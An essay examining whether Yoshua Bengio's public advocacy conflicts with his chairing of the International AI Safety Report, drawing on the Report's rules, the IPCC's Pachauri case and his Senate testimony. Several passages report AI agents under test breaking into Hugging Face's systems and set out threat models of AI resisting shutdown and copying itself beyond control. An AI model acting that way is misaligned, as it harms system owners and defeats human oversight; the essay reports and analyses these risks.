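# Yoshua Bengio's public advocacy while chairing the International AI Safety Report

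## The report, its rules and the powers of its chair

Yoshua Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist, a professor at the Université de Montréal and the founder of Mila, the Quebec AI institute. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for work on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks that underlies nearly all current AI. Since November 2023 he has chaired the International AI Safety Report (the Report), which reviews the scientific evidence on what advanced AI can do, what risks it carries and how people might reduce them. More than 30 countries and international organisations back the Report.

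The Report makes no policy recommendations, but its Chair makes many when speaking for himself. He has urged particular laws, signed open letters asking for limits on AI development and founded a nonprofit laboratory, LawZero, to pursue a kind of AI he considers safer. Whether one person can properly chair the Report and also advocate in these ways depends partly on the Chair's role and the rules that apply to it.

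### Mandate and editions

The Report originated at the AI Safety Summit that the UK hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The governments there agreed to build a shared understanding of the risks of "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day, and the UK, as host, commissioned Bengio to lead the work. Mila's announcement, *Yoshua Bengio commissioned by the UK*, used the working title "State of the Science" and described a summary of existing research that would make no policy or regulatory recommendations. Detailed rules were not published until three months later. The other countries at the summit agreed to support the Report, and they nominate experts to advise on it.

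In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio names the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, as the inspiration for the AI Report. The AI Report resembles the IPCC only loosely. Government delegates approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, while the countries' nominees to the AI Report comment on drafts and the Chair decides.

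The UK government (2024) published an interim edition on 17 May 2024, in time for a summit in Seoul. The first full edition followed on 29 January 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris. Two shorter Key Updates came out that autumn. When the International AI Safety Report team released the first, it explained that the field was moving too quickly for a single annual report. The Chair's office announced the second edition on 3 February 2026 (International AI Safety Report, 2026), and the organisers presented it at that month's summit in India.

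A secretariat runs the process. It began as a UK government operation, but the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists nine secretariat staff at the UK AI Security Institute and five at Mila. More than a third of the named staff therefore work at Mila, which Bengio founded and where he remains scientific adviser. The report discloses these affiliations in its front matter, but they mean that the secretariat is not wholly separate from him.

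### The rules of February 2024

On 1 February 2024 the UK government published 33 numbered rules for the Report, its *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). Bengio, as Chair, had agreed them with the Expert Advisory Panel, a group of experts nominated by the participating countries, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), so he helped set the rules for his own role.

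The Report's policy neutrality comes from rule 11: "Reports will be neutral on policy issues and will not make policy recommendations." Rule 7 calls for transparency about sources and about "the interests of those contributing to outputs". It applies to the Chair as much as to any writer, but there is no declaration form, no list of the interests that count, and no one assigned to collect or judge them. A contributor could plausibly claim to satisfy rule 7 by printing an affiliation next to their name.

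Rule 16 makes the Chair ultimately responsible for the Report from beginning to end. Rule 17 gives him the final decision on its scope, the membership of the writing group, and its content, including the wording of the final version. He also appoints the senior advisers and chairs the meetings of the Expert Advisory Panel, which reviews his drafts.

A country's nominee who thinks a draft overstates some risk can object at the panel meetings, held at least twice for each report. The secretariat collects the comments and coordinates the edits. The Chair and the secretariat then try to bring the panel to a consensus, as rule 31 requires. If they fail, the Chair decides the substance of the dispute under rule 32. The panel next receives a near-final version, and a member who still disagrees may, under rule 33, have the differing view noted in a footnote or an appendix.

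A nominee on the panel cannot block a sentence but can make an objection public. This is a real but limited check, because it depends on a member being willing to dissent in print, and the rules don't offer the same option to the writers, whom the Chair picks. It also suits disputes over wording better than disputes over scope, because readers can spot a contested sentence more easily than a missing chapter.

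The second edition narrowed the Report's scope to "emerging risks", those arising at the frontier of AI capabilities. It leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, all of which the 2025 edition had addressed. Bengio writes in his foreword that the change followed extensive consultation and that a narrower Report would complement other efforts, including a new UN panel. That reason is sensible, but under rule 17 the decision would still have been his.

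Bengio seems to have chosen critics of his views as well as allies. Sayash Kapoor is in the writing group for the second edition, and Arvind Narayanan is a senior adviser. Both are Princeton computer scientists who have argued at length that AI is a "normal technology" and that fears of a sudden catastrophe are misplaced. Hinton and Stuart Russell, who largely share Bengio's worries, are also senior advisers.

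### What the rules leave open

Rule 11 applies to "Reports", and the rules on objectivity, acknowledging disagreement and the quality of sources also apply to the document. None of the 33 rules covers what the Chair may say elsewhere, so as far as the published text goes, he may endorse a bill while editing the chapter on risk management. The rules also don't set a term of office for the Chair or a procedure for him to step aside from a question in which he has a stake, although rule 25 requires the advisory panel's membership to be re-evaluated after every summit.

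Outside advocacy by the chair does not breach rule 11. One could argue that a duty on the chair is implied, since a neutral report loses some of its worth if readers associate it with a campaigner. That may be a good argument about prudence and trust, but it doesn't change what the rule covers. The government could have written a rule of conduct for the chair but published none, and any terms in Bengio's contract or letter of appointment would be separate from the document that contains rule 11. Anyone who wants to show that he acted improperly needs a different standard, such as a general test for conflict of interest, or evidence that his views distorted the report's text.

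It is unclear whether the 2024 rules still apply. Rule 14 calls for a review before any further reports, and Rule 15 limits the rules after it to the "first two iterations", which turned out to be the interim edition and the January 2025 edition. On a strict reading, the Chair's powers and the dissent procedure lapsed after the January 2025 edition, while the requirements for neutrality and transparency about interests continued. The UK government's web page for the rules, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), logs no revision to them since publication. The only logged change is a new list of panel members on 4 July 2025, when planning for the second edition was well advanced. The Report has since moved to its own website, so a newer set of rules may exist.

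The old arrangement seems to have carried over in practice, though some of the wording changed. The disclaimer in the second edition repeats the substance of rule 16, that the Chair has ultimate responsibility and oversaw the work from beginning to end. But Bengio and colleagues also write that the independent writing team, under his leadership, "jointly had full discretion over its content", which is different from the Chair having the final word. The likeliest explanation is that the newer phrase concerns independence from governments and companies and leaves open who settles a dispute among the writers.

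The wording of the neutrality rule has also changed. Rule 11 excludes all policy recommendations, while the second edition excludes only "specific" ones, a word that also appears in the Australian government's *Second key update* (2025). The change may matter little, but a sentence such as "policymakers should invest in evaluation" would break the older wording and arguably be allowed under the newer.

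### The editions and his outside acts, by date

Bengio testified to the US Senate in July 2023, more than three months before the Bletchley summit. The Report did not exist then, so he cannot have been using the office of Chair to promote his views. If anything, the timing is relevant to the UK government's decision to pick him, since he had already told legislators in public what he thought they should do. The same reasoning does not apply to his statement to a Senate forum that December, because he was Chair by then.

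| Date | The Report | Bengio's other acts and posts |
|---|---|---|
| 22 March 2023 | | Signs an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems |
| 30 May 2023 | | Signs a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI |
| **25 July 2023** | **No Report and no Chair yet** | **Testifies before a US Senate subcommittee** |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley summit; the UK commissions the Report with Bengio as Chair | |
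| 6 December 2023 | | Submits a statement to a US Senate forum on AI risk |
| 1 February 2024 | UK government publishes the rules | |
| 17 May 2024 | Interim edition | |
| August 2024 | | Backs SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill |
| 29 January 2025 | First full edition | |
| 3 June 2025 | | Launches LawZero |
| 22 September 2025 | | Signs a call for international "red lines" on AI |
| 15 October 2025 | First Key Update | |
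| 22 October 2025 | | Signs a statement asking for a prohibition on developing superintelligence |
| 25 November 2025 | Second Key Update | |
| 3 February 2026 | Second edition | |
| 3 March 2026 | | Becomes co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI |
| 23 September 2026 | | Publishes his speech to the UN Security Council |
| October 2026 | | Joins a call to cut hacking-capable models off from the internet by default |

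The dates in the two columns interleave closely. In October 2025, a Key Update and a statement calling for a prohibition came out a week apart. This timing doesn't prove that either the report or the advocacy influenced the other, but it does mean officials and journalists often encountered Bengio as both Chair and campaigner in the same month.

Bengio intervened publicly more often in the second half of 2026, after AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kervin (2026) reports in *Scientists want tighter controls after AI containment failures* that more than 400 colleagues, including Hinton, joined Bengio in the October call on models capable of hacking. Bengio's website links to opinion pieces in *Time*, the *Financial Times* and *Transformer*, the last headlined "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies".

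### The UN panel and the next edition

Bengio has held a second, similar official post since March 2026, as co-chair of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel's members elected him and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate, at their first meeting on 3 March. The General Assembly had created the panel by resolution on 26 August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 from more than 2,600 applicants. The panel produces a yearly assessment of the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military domain, and it may add short briefs on urgent matters. Like the Report, it does not prescribe policy.

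The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is separate from the Report and has its own secretariat inside the UN. Bengio's authority on the Panel, unlike his authority over the Report, comes from a vote of his fellow members. The Panel's disclosure duty is also firmer than rule 7. Members must disclose all financial, professional or personal interests that could create a conflict, according to the Panel's *FAQ*. Its *Panel Members* lists 40 people, including Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, who were both senior advisers to the Report's second edition.

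Bengio has had the same problem at the UN of keeping his official statements apart from his personal ones. The panel issued a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and its first brief, on the Hugging Face breach, on 21 September. The press release for the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), quotes him as co-chair saying that the incident "raises serious questions about the way AI agents are currently trained". Two days later he published his speech to the Security Council, in which he blamed the leading companies for offering "no convincing technical solutions" (Bengio, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*).

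Bengio appears to still chair the Report. In *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit* (January 2025), the UK government confirmed him as Chair only for that year and promised to provide the secretariat until the countries agreed on a long-term home. The second edition still names him as Chair. The World Economic Forum's undated biography, *Yoshua Bengio*, says he holds both this post and his UN role, so it must date from March 2026 or later.

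As of early December 2026, no one seems to have publicly announced a third edition, its date or its chair. Each edition so far has come out around an international AI summit, and the next summit is in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The UN panel's next annual report is due for a meeting in New York a month earlier. If a third edition goes ahead, rule 14 would require another review of the rules before publication, and that review could settle what the Chair may say in his own name.

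## What would count as a conflict of interest, and what critics have charged

### Interests, strong views and appearances

People use "conflict of interest" loosely, for anything from a bribe to a firmly held opinion. The most careful definition comes from medicine, where doctors who advise on drugs often have ties to the companies that make them. In the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* (2009), a committee of the US Institute of Medicine defined a conflict of interest as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence someone's professional judgement about a primary one.

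The primary interest is whatever the role exists to serve, which for the Chair is an accurate and balanced account of the evidence. The committee counted money as a secondary interest, along with professional advancement, recognition for personal achievement, and favours to friends, students or colleagues. Most of these are respectable aims. Policies concentrate on money because it is easier to measure and regulate, though the committee didn't think money necessarily corrupts more than the other interests.

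A conflict in this sense exists whether or not the person gives in to it. Promising not to be influenced is therefore no defence, since outsiders can't inspect motives. The committee also rejected the defence that people should judge the work instead, because most people who rely on expert judgements cannot check them, and those who can may find the fault too late. Accusing Bengio of a conflict is therefore not an attack on his integrity, and he can't rebut the accusation by citing his integrity.

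The conflict of interest policy of the IPCC (2024) defines a conflict more narrowly, as a situation where someone could secure "a direct and material gain" through an IPCC report's conclusions. A strongly held view from which the person gains nothing personally is a bias rather than a conflict, and the IPCC handles bias by choosing authors who disagree with each other.

Under the IPCC's test, an intellectual commitment, such as Bengio's long-stated belief that advanced AI could escape human control, counts as bias rather than a conflict of interest. The medical definition is slightly broader and could include a scientist's desire for the recognition that comes with being proved right about a claim he has publicly defended. But read that way, it would cover almost every expert with a published opinion, including Kapoor and Narayanan, the sceptics Bengio brought into the second edition. The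 IPCC's distinction is more useful here. A committed Chair could still slant a text without any financial gain, but the remedy for bias is a balanced team rather than recusal.

Advocacy is different again because it is an activity. Urging a legislature to pass a bill may reveal a commitment and change how readers receive the Report, but it brings the advocate no material gain by itself. The IPCC's disclosure form covers expert testimony, but only when it is given for a company or other organisation. Outside work can also create what the medical committee called a conflict of commitment, where a campaign or second institution takes up time owed to the first. Someone could fairly raise that concern about Bengio, given how many positions he holds, but it would be about how he divides his time.

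Many codes tell people to avoid even the appearance of a conflict. The medical committee disliked the phrase because a loose standard of appearances allows charges over circumstances that look suspicious only to "uninformed people or predisposed reporters". The IPCC's answer is to require people to disclose any potential conflict, which it defines as circumstances that could lead a reasonable person to question their objectivity. Others then decide whether the conflict is real and what, if anything, to do about it.

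### The honest broker and the issue advocate

The American policy scholar Roger Pielke Jr. describes advocacy in terms that don't depend on anyone's finances. In his account, an issue advocate tries to narrow the choices open to decision-makers, often to a single one, while an honest broker tries to clarify or widen them. In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, Pielke compares the honest broker to a travel website, which lists possible destinations without recommending one. He also describes a "science arbiter", who answers factual questions for decision-makers, and a "pure scientist", who prefers not to engage with policy at all.

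Pielke accepts advocacy by scientists and calls issue advocacy fundamental to a healthy democracy, but he objects to the "stealth issue advocate", who hides advocacy behind a façade of science. According to *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*, a review of his book in Issues in Science and Technology, he has accused the IPCC of stealth advocacy for sneaking assumptions into its analysis.

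By these definitions, the Report is mostly science arbitration, with some honest brokering where it sets out ways to manage risk. Bengio is openly an issue advocate when he backs a bill. Pielke's scheme does not rule out one person doing both, provided the advocacy stays out of the Report. If advocacy influenced the Report, its neutral form would make the problem worse, because readers would mistake a campaigner's selection of evidence for a balanced survey.

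Pielke also thinks it is very hard for any one person to act as arbiter or broker on a heated subject, because everyone has biases and nobody knows everything relevant, so the job is best done by committee. The Report's use of more than 100 contributors is consistent with this advice, but the Chair's final say over its wording is less so.

### The charge in four premises

A full charge of conflict of interest against Bengio holds only if he controls the text as Chair, he has a secondary interest, that interest could sway his judgement, and the safeguards do not contain it.

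Judging by the formal rules, the Chair's control is the easiest point to establish. The 2024 rules gave him the final say on scope, writers and wording. Those rules may have lapsed, however, and Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, say that the experts collectively had discretion over the second edition. Drafts and panel comments would show how much his formal power mattered in practice. The claim that he controlled the report would fail if they showed the writers or the panel settling disputed passages against him, and would be very strong if they showed his own wording replacing theirs on contested points.

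A secondary interest would be a salary, a grant, a patent or a post at an institution that the Report's conclusions could help. The obvious candidate is LawZero, whose backers include the Gates Foundation, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and the Future of Life Institute, according to Fortune (2026). LawZero launched in June 2025, after the first full edition, and the IPCC's policy excludes interests that may arise in the future. But the policy does cover a pending job application, so if Bengio was already raising money for the laboratory while that edition was in draft, a committee applying the same policy would probably treat the interest as current. Evidence that he had no such plans until 2025 would remove this objection to the first edition but not to the second.

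The main question is whether the interest could sway him. The medical committee said undue influence is more likely when the interest is valuable, the relationship is long and close, and the person has wide discretion. A founder's tie to his own laboratory is about as close as such ties get, and the Chair has wide discretion. But any gain from the Report's text would be indirect, because the Report doesn't fund or license anything. A doctor on a drug panel, by contrast, may vote on a product in which he owns shares. A finding that loss of control is plausible would help every AI safety laboratory slightly, and LawZero perhaps no more than its rivals. The claim would be much stronger if an edition singled out LawZero's research programme as promising, or if a funder cited the Report as its reason for a grant.

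The safeguards would contain the conflict if Bengio had filed a declaration, someone independent had assessed it, and he had stepped back from passages that concerned his laboratory. The 2024 rules do not explicitly require any of these steps. The advisory panel's reviews and its members' right to a printed dissent provide some accountability. The medical committee considered a conflict less serious when there was accountability, provided the reviewers were independent and had no conflicts themselves. Bengio may also have filed a declaration privately. The IPCC, for example, keeps its forms confidential, so the lack of a public declaration is only weak evidence that the secretariat has none.

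The report's text alone cannot settle whether Bengio has a conflict of interest. A conflict is a risk of bias, so one could exist even if the report is fair. If the report is slanted, the cause could be sincere conviction rather than self-interest.

### The precedent of Rajendra Pachauri

The nearest precedent is the case of Rajendra Pachauri, who chaired the IPCC without pay while running The Energy and Resources Institute (TERI), an Indian research charity. In December 2009 the *Sunday Telegraph* ran a feature by Christopher Booker and Richard North alleging that he was making a fortune from links with carbon trading companies. They wrote that his payments from other organisations "must run into millions of dollars".

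TERI had responded with a press release detailing more than $250,000 that companies with a stake in climate policy had paid it for Pachauri's services over three and a half years. Pielke (2009) thought this made things worse and charged, more narrowly, that it put Pachauri "unambiguously in violation" of the conflict policies of the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN, the IPCC's parent bodies.

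A second episode followed in January 2010, after the IPCC's 2007 report turned out to contain a false claim that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035. The claim came from a speculative remark by the glaciologist Syed Hasnain, who later joined TERI. Pielke (2010), in *Sorry But This Stinks*, gave a timeline in which Pachauri dismissed questions about the science as "voodoo science" in the days before TERI announced funding for glacier research. Pielke wrote that this was a classic financial conflict of interest if the timeline was right, and he invited corrections.

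TERI asked the auditors KPMG to examine Pachauri's accounts and tax returns, along with its own books, for April 2008 to December 2009. Monbiot (2010) reported in *The Smearing of an Innocent man* that the fees for Pachauri's outside work had gone to TERI and none had come back to him. He drew a salary of £45,000 and earned less than £2,200 on top, mostly in royalties. KPMG found no evidence of "personal fiduciary benefits" that would have created a conflict of interest. The *Sunday Telegraph* removed its article about him and apologised in August 2010, five months after KPMG finished, according to Monbiot and Randerson, in *IPCC Head Pachauri’s Financial Dealings Spotless, Review Concludes*.

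KPMG's finding refuted the claim that Pachauri had enriched himself. Pielke's complaint remained valid in part, because the auditors confirmed that the money went to the institute Pachauri directed. Under the medical committee's approach, payments to an institution raise less concern than payments to a person, but they still count. This part of the Pachauri case most resembles Bengio's, because any gain goes to a nonprofit whose leader cares about it and is unpaid or modestly paid. However, Pachauri's institute took fees from companies, whereas LawZero's named backers are mainly philanthropic. On the other hand, governments elected Pachauri and approved the IPCC's summaries, so he had less control over the text than Bengio had under his report's rules.

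In March 2010, the UN Secretary-General and Pachauri asked the InterAcademy Council, a network of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. The Council's report, *Climate change assessments*, appeared that August. The reviewers did not investigate the accusations against Pachauri, but they reported that the IPCC had no conflict-of-interest or disclosure policy for its leaders or authors, and that the WMO's code covered WMO staff. Pielke's claim of an unambiguous violation is hard to sustain because no one had written a rule for Pachauri's role. The Chair of the AI Report is in a similar position, apart from the general duty of transparency in rule 7.

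The reviewers recommended a rigorous policy covering everyone from the IPCC's chair to its technical staff. They wrote that a conflict means "something more than a strong view or bias" and ordinarily involves money. But they also suggested looking for signs of a fixed position in a person's testimony, speeches and publications, as the US National Research Council does. Under such a policy, an official would read Bengio's Senate testimony before settling on a team of writers, so that the team could balance his views. This would not imply that he was wrong to testify.

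The reviewers were blunter about advocacy. "Straying into advocacy can only hurt IPCC's credibility", they wrote, and leaders who speak publicly about the assessments should avoid personal opinions. Audiences may take a leader's opinion as the official position "regardless of how the representative voices his or her views". This is more awkward for Bengio than anything in the conflict rules, because if it is true, his disclaimers don't work. However, the reviewers didn't test this claim, and their advice was about protecting credibility when leaders present the reports, not about preventing improper gain.

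Harold Shapiro, the economist who led the review, put more weight on openness. He told reporters that at its first meeting his committee had each member lay out their views and biases so that the others could allow for them (United Nations, *Press Conference by InterAcademy Council on its Review*, 2010). Pachauri said the same day that he had disclosed a board seat and passed on "every penny" of the fees, and that he did not advocate any particular response to climate change (United Nations, *Press Conference by Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change on Review of Procedures*, 2010). Bengio could not make that last claim, since he has backed particular bills.

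The IPCC adopted its conflict-of-interest policy in November 2011. Candidates for its leadership submit a disclosure form before the election, and a standing committee can bar anyone whose conflict it can't resolve. Leaders update their forms every year. A person may resolve a conflict by selling the asset that causes it or staying out of the relevant decisions. The committee may tolerate an unresolved conflict for an author with a unique contribution if it publicly explains why, but the policy has no such exception for the IPCC's chair.

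By October 2013 the committee could report full compliance, according to the IPCC (2018). It had asked one co-chair to clarify her other role as a government representative at UN climate negotiations, and it sought advice on whether IPCC leaders who sit on negotiating delegations have a conflict. This is the IPCC's closest parallel to the question about Bengio, although he speaks for himself rather than for a government.

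If the IPCC's policy applied to the AI Report, Bengio would have to disclose his post at LawZero, because the policy lists nonprofit board seats among the interests that may need to be disclosed. A committee would then decide whether he stood to gain directly and materially. His open letters, which he signed in his own name and without pay, would count as evidence of bias.

### How other bodies handle disclosure

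International scientific bodies differ mainly in how much they let outsiders see. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) places the European Medicines Agency (EMA) at the open end of a spectrum, the World Health Organization (WHO) in the middle and the IPCC at the confidential end.

| Body | What it does with members' interests |
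|---|---|
| EMA | Publishes individual disclosure forms in a searchable database |
| WHO | Discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports |
| IPCC | Keeps forms confidential; a standing committee reviews them |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Requires members to disclose; its July 2026 report included no individual declarations |
| AI Safety Report | Prints affiliations; the 2024 rules provide for no form and no reviewer |

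The EMA's approach lets any journalist or rival check a declaration, but it reduces members' privacy. The IPCC asks the public to trust a committee, but the committee can question people and bar them, which a database can't do. Adding a form for the AI Report would not be hard, since the IPCC's is only a few pages of yes-or-no questions with space for details.

It also matters who writes the rules. Governments set the IPCC's conflict-of-interest policy in plenary. Oweke points out in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs must write its rules themselves. Bengio is one of the co-chairs, so he has helped design the checks on himself both there and at the International AI Safety Report. This is a weakness in how governments set up the two bodies, and they could correct it.

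### Who has criticised Bengio, and for what

As of early December 2026, no named critic seems to have publicly accused Bengio of a conflict of interest over the AI Safety Report. His critics have instead objected to his opinions, his open letters and the people he associates with.

The sharpest criticism of Bengio has been about his prior views. The Canadian AI researcher Richard Sutton, who turned down Bengio's request to sign the 2023 letter calling for a pause, told Brownell (2023), in *Doom, Inc*, that "Yoshua and Geoff [Hinton] have gone to the side of fear". He added that neither man provided worthwhile arguments and that he was "extremely disappointed in both of them". Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) described Bengio and Hinton as "deeply invested in the idea that there is no limit" to what their creations could do. "Invested" there means intellectually committed, after years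 of defending neural networks against doubters. Nicole Janssen, an AI entrepreneur who sits with Bengio on a council advising the Canadian government, made a milder complaint to The Logic, that much of his and Hinton's narrative "is very negative on AI". All of these criticisms concern bias, and Sutton's is essentially that Bengio is wrong.

Criticism over donors also began with the letters. Brownell described them as part of a "coordinated and well-funded global effort" to persuade the public that AI threatens humanity's existence, and she traced money from Open Philanthropy to both organisations behind them. Ramón Brena, a retired researcher who had signed the pause letter but declined to sign the later statement on extinction, told her that the links deserved more scrutiny. Bengio replied that he was not affiliated with either organisation and did not identify as a follower of effective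 altruism, a movement that urges people to do the most good they can with their money and careers. The Future of Life Institute, which ran the pause letter, said Open Philanthropy had not funded the institute since 2020.

Signing letters from two campaign groups that share a donor is weak evidence of a personal interest. Bengio's position changed in 2025, when Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute became backers of LawZero, which he launched. The Decoder's *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero to develop safe AI systems* noted that many of the donors belonged to the effective altruism movement, which unnamed critics fault for neglecting immediate problems such as bias. Their criticism was of the movement's priorities, and the article did not connect the donors to the Report.

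No named critic seems to have alleged an institutional conflict of interest, in which LawZero or Mila might benefit from what the Report says, even though the definitions would apply most strongly to this kind of conflict. Informed people may see no problem, or few of them may have looked.

### The July 2026 critique of the UN panel

Missing disclosure is the only ground on which named academics have published a detailed case, and that case was against the UN panel. Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden published it on 8 July 2026, a week after the panel's preliminary report. Bengio and Ressa led that report, and several members of the Mila community contributed to it, according to Mila.

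Tucker and colleagues argue that the panel has not shown its independence from industry or governments. The report names its funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but gives no amounts or conditions and doesn't separate money from in-kind help. It contains no declarations of individual members' interests. Tucker and colleagues add that this is "not evidence of capture". The panel's FAQ requires members to disclose conflicts, so they may well have declared interests privately.

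They also question how the panel chose its subjects. Frontier AI and catastrophic risk come first, while the harms and inequalities of existing systems get much less coverage. They write that these emphases "mirror the research agendas of some of the Panel's most prominent members". They do not name Bengio, though he is an obvious candidate. They say that they do not doubt these members' integrity and that they object to the panel's method. Unless the panel explains how it ranked its topics, readers can't tell whether a topic is prominent because the panel weighed it carefully or because of who sits on the panel.

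Tucker and colleagues' demand is reasonable and fairly framed. The overlap they point to is weak evidence of bias by itself, because experts tend to study what they think matters and governments tend to appoint experts in what worries them. But it does suggest what to ask of the AI Safety Report, whose second edition also narrowed its scope towards frontier risks. Bengio gave a reason for that choice in his foreword, which is more than Tucker and colleagues found at the UN but less than a published method for ranking topics.

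Tucker and colleagues also argue that the panel's forty experts must have disagreed, yet it presented a smooth consensus and noted only that no member endorsed every point. They object that the panel warned against relying on developers' assessments of their own systems, then based its claims about capabilities largely on evidence from developers and people close to them. They also criticise it for calling existing governance inadequate without building on the EU AI Act, the Council of Europe's AI convention or China's binding rules. They fear that this could push states towards improvised measures, such as the US directive of June 2026 that made Anthropic disable two models worldwide for 18 days. However, they credit the panel with recognising how concentrated power over AI has become.

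They ask for five things: a published method for reaching conclusions, records of deliberations, visible disagreement, stronger management of interests, and structural protection from donors and the UN's own bureaucracy. They want every member to declare their interests fully and publicly, and a standing committee with rules on recusal, because they think disclosure alone is insufficient. They also disclose an interest of their own, that Dignum served on the UN body that recommended creating the panel. They assign the first three requests to the panel, and so partly to Bengio as co-chair, and the management of interests to the member states and the UN Secretariat.

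## What he told the US Senate before and after his appointment

### Letters and testimony before November 2023

Bengio was already warning in public about advanced AI when the UK chose him as Chair. In March 2023 he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a US campaign group, asking AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for six months. In May he signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

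According to Brownell, the Future of Life Institute cited the involvement of Bengio, Hinton and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, when it emailed Brena to ask him to sign the second statement. The institute told Brena that it wanted to "mainstream and legitimize" debate about the most severe risks.

Bengio gave a much fuller account of the laws he wanted on 25 July 2023, when he testified with Amodei and Russell before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he told the senators that he had once expected human-level AI to take between a few decades and a century, but now thought a few years to a couple of decades plausible. He said that Hinton and LeCun agreed about the timing, though LeCun has publicly dismissed fears of catastrophe.

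Bengio described three ways very capable AI could do great harm. People could use it as a weapon, for instance to design a pathogen. It could fail by accident, as when a biased system refuses loans to people of colour. Or people could lose control of it, because an AI pursuing almost any goal may work out that it can't succeed if someone turns it off, and so resist shutdown. He thought this loss of control could happen within a few years. He conceded that the most extreme risks were very uncertain, but argued that their size justified acting early.

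His three main recommendations were regulation, much more research on safety, and work on countermeasures against "rogue" AIs. He wanted regulators to scrutinise AI more closely than drugs, transport or nuclear power, and he wanted criminal penalties for developing systems with dangerous capabilities. A longer list of ideas included licences for companies and people who work with highly capable systems, a register of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and a UN agency like the one that inspects nuclear facilities. He did not repeat the call for a six-month pause. His closest proposal was to impose strict requirements or bans on advanced AI that might develop goals of its own, until there was clear evidence of its safety.

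He went further in his answers to senators, according to the official record, *Oversight of A.I.* (U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024). Asked about threats to elections, he said one immediate fix was to stop companies releasing more large pretrained models, which anyone can cheaply adapt to produce propaganda. He wanted social media accounts limited to people who had proved their identity. He also wanted a single US agency for AI, because nobody could yet write every necessary protection into law. When Senator Josh Hawley asked each witness for one or two priorities, Bengio asked Congress to ensure that safety got as much investment as capabilities, partly through direct funding for nonprofit organisations.

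He also told the senators that, by his calculations, good regulation might cut the probability of a rogue AI "by maybe a factor of 100". He didn't show those calculations at the hearing or include the figure in his written testimony. The figure is best read as an expression of confidence. The Report's rules on sources would presumably exclude such a number.

Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, told the witnesses at the start that they had provided "objective, fact-based views" of the dangers, though much of what they had submitted was forecast and judgement. He was not persuaded of everything, and said he didn't think a pause was going to happen. But his compliment shows how easily a legislator can take a distinguished scientist's opinion as a finding, and Bengio did not yet have an official title to make that more likely.

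### The statement of December 2023

Bengio submitted his second Senate document on 6 December, five weeks after his appointment, to a forum on AI risk and "doomsday scenarios". His main recommendation in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (Bengio, 2023) was that developers who intend to build an AI capable enough to cause a catastrophe should have to demonstrate that it will be safe before they fully train and deploy it. He compared this to drug approval, where the company has to prove that a medicine is safe. He thought the rule would also push companies to spend more on safety research, because they would need the results to get permission.

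Bengio asked for appropriate scientific evidence that a system was "sufficiently safe", but he didn't specify what evidence would count or how safe a system must be. He wrote in the same statement that no one knows how to create advanced AI that reliably follows its developers' intent, and that perfect safety may never be achievable. If no existing method can provide the evidence, the rule would in effect ban the most powerful systems until someone invents one. Many people who share his fears would accept such a ban, but senators would want to know about that effect before voting.

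He also wanted governments to require a secure off-switch that a regulator could trigger. He argued against relying on developers to unplug a dangerous AI, the usual answer to such fears, because an unscrupulous developer might have ordered the dangerous behaviour and an honest one might be earning too much from the system to stop it. A regulator with a switch could shut the system down in both cases. The switch would do less against an AI that had already copied itself to other computers, a danger he raised elsewhere in the statement. He presented the switch as only one of several layers of defence.

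Registration would let the regulator know which systems to watch. Developers often don't know what a model can do until they have built it, so Bengio proposed treating the amount of computing power used in training as a rough guide to danger. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had just introduced reporting requirements on this basis. Bengio called the order an important first step but noted that it imposed no controls.

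He proposed that a regulator, not the company's chief executive, should decide on open release, which lets anyone download a model. He pointed out that researchers had stripped the safety protections from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. Once thousands of people have copies of a model, nobody can tell the government where the copies are or what their owners are doing with them. He contrasted this with uranium, whose location governments do know.

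He acknowledged that restricting open release could leave a few companies or governments with all the power. He proposed that governments fund several nonprofit frontier laboratories in different liberal democracies. These would share information and work on safety and defences, so that if one laboratory's AI escaped control or fell into the wrong hands, the others could help protect everyone else. There is some tension here, because the plan would mean more organisations building the systems he feared. He warned against setting off a race in the same statement.

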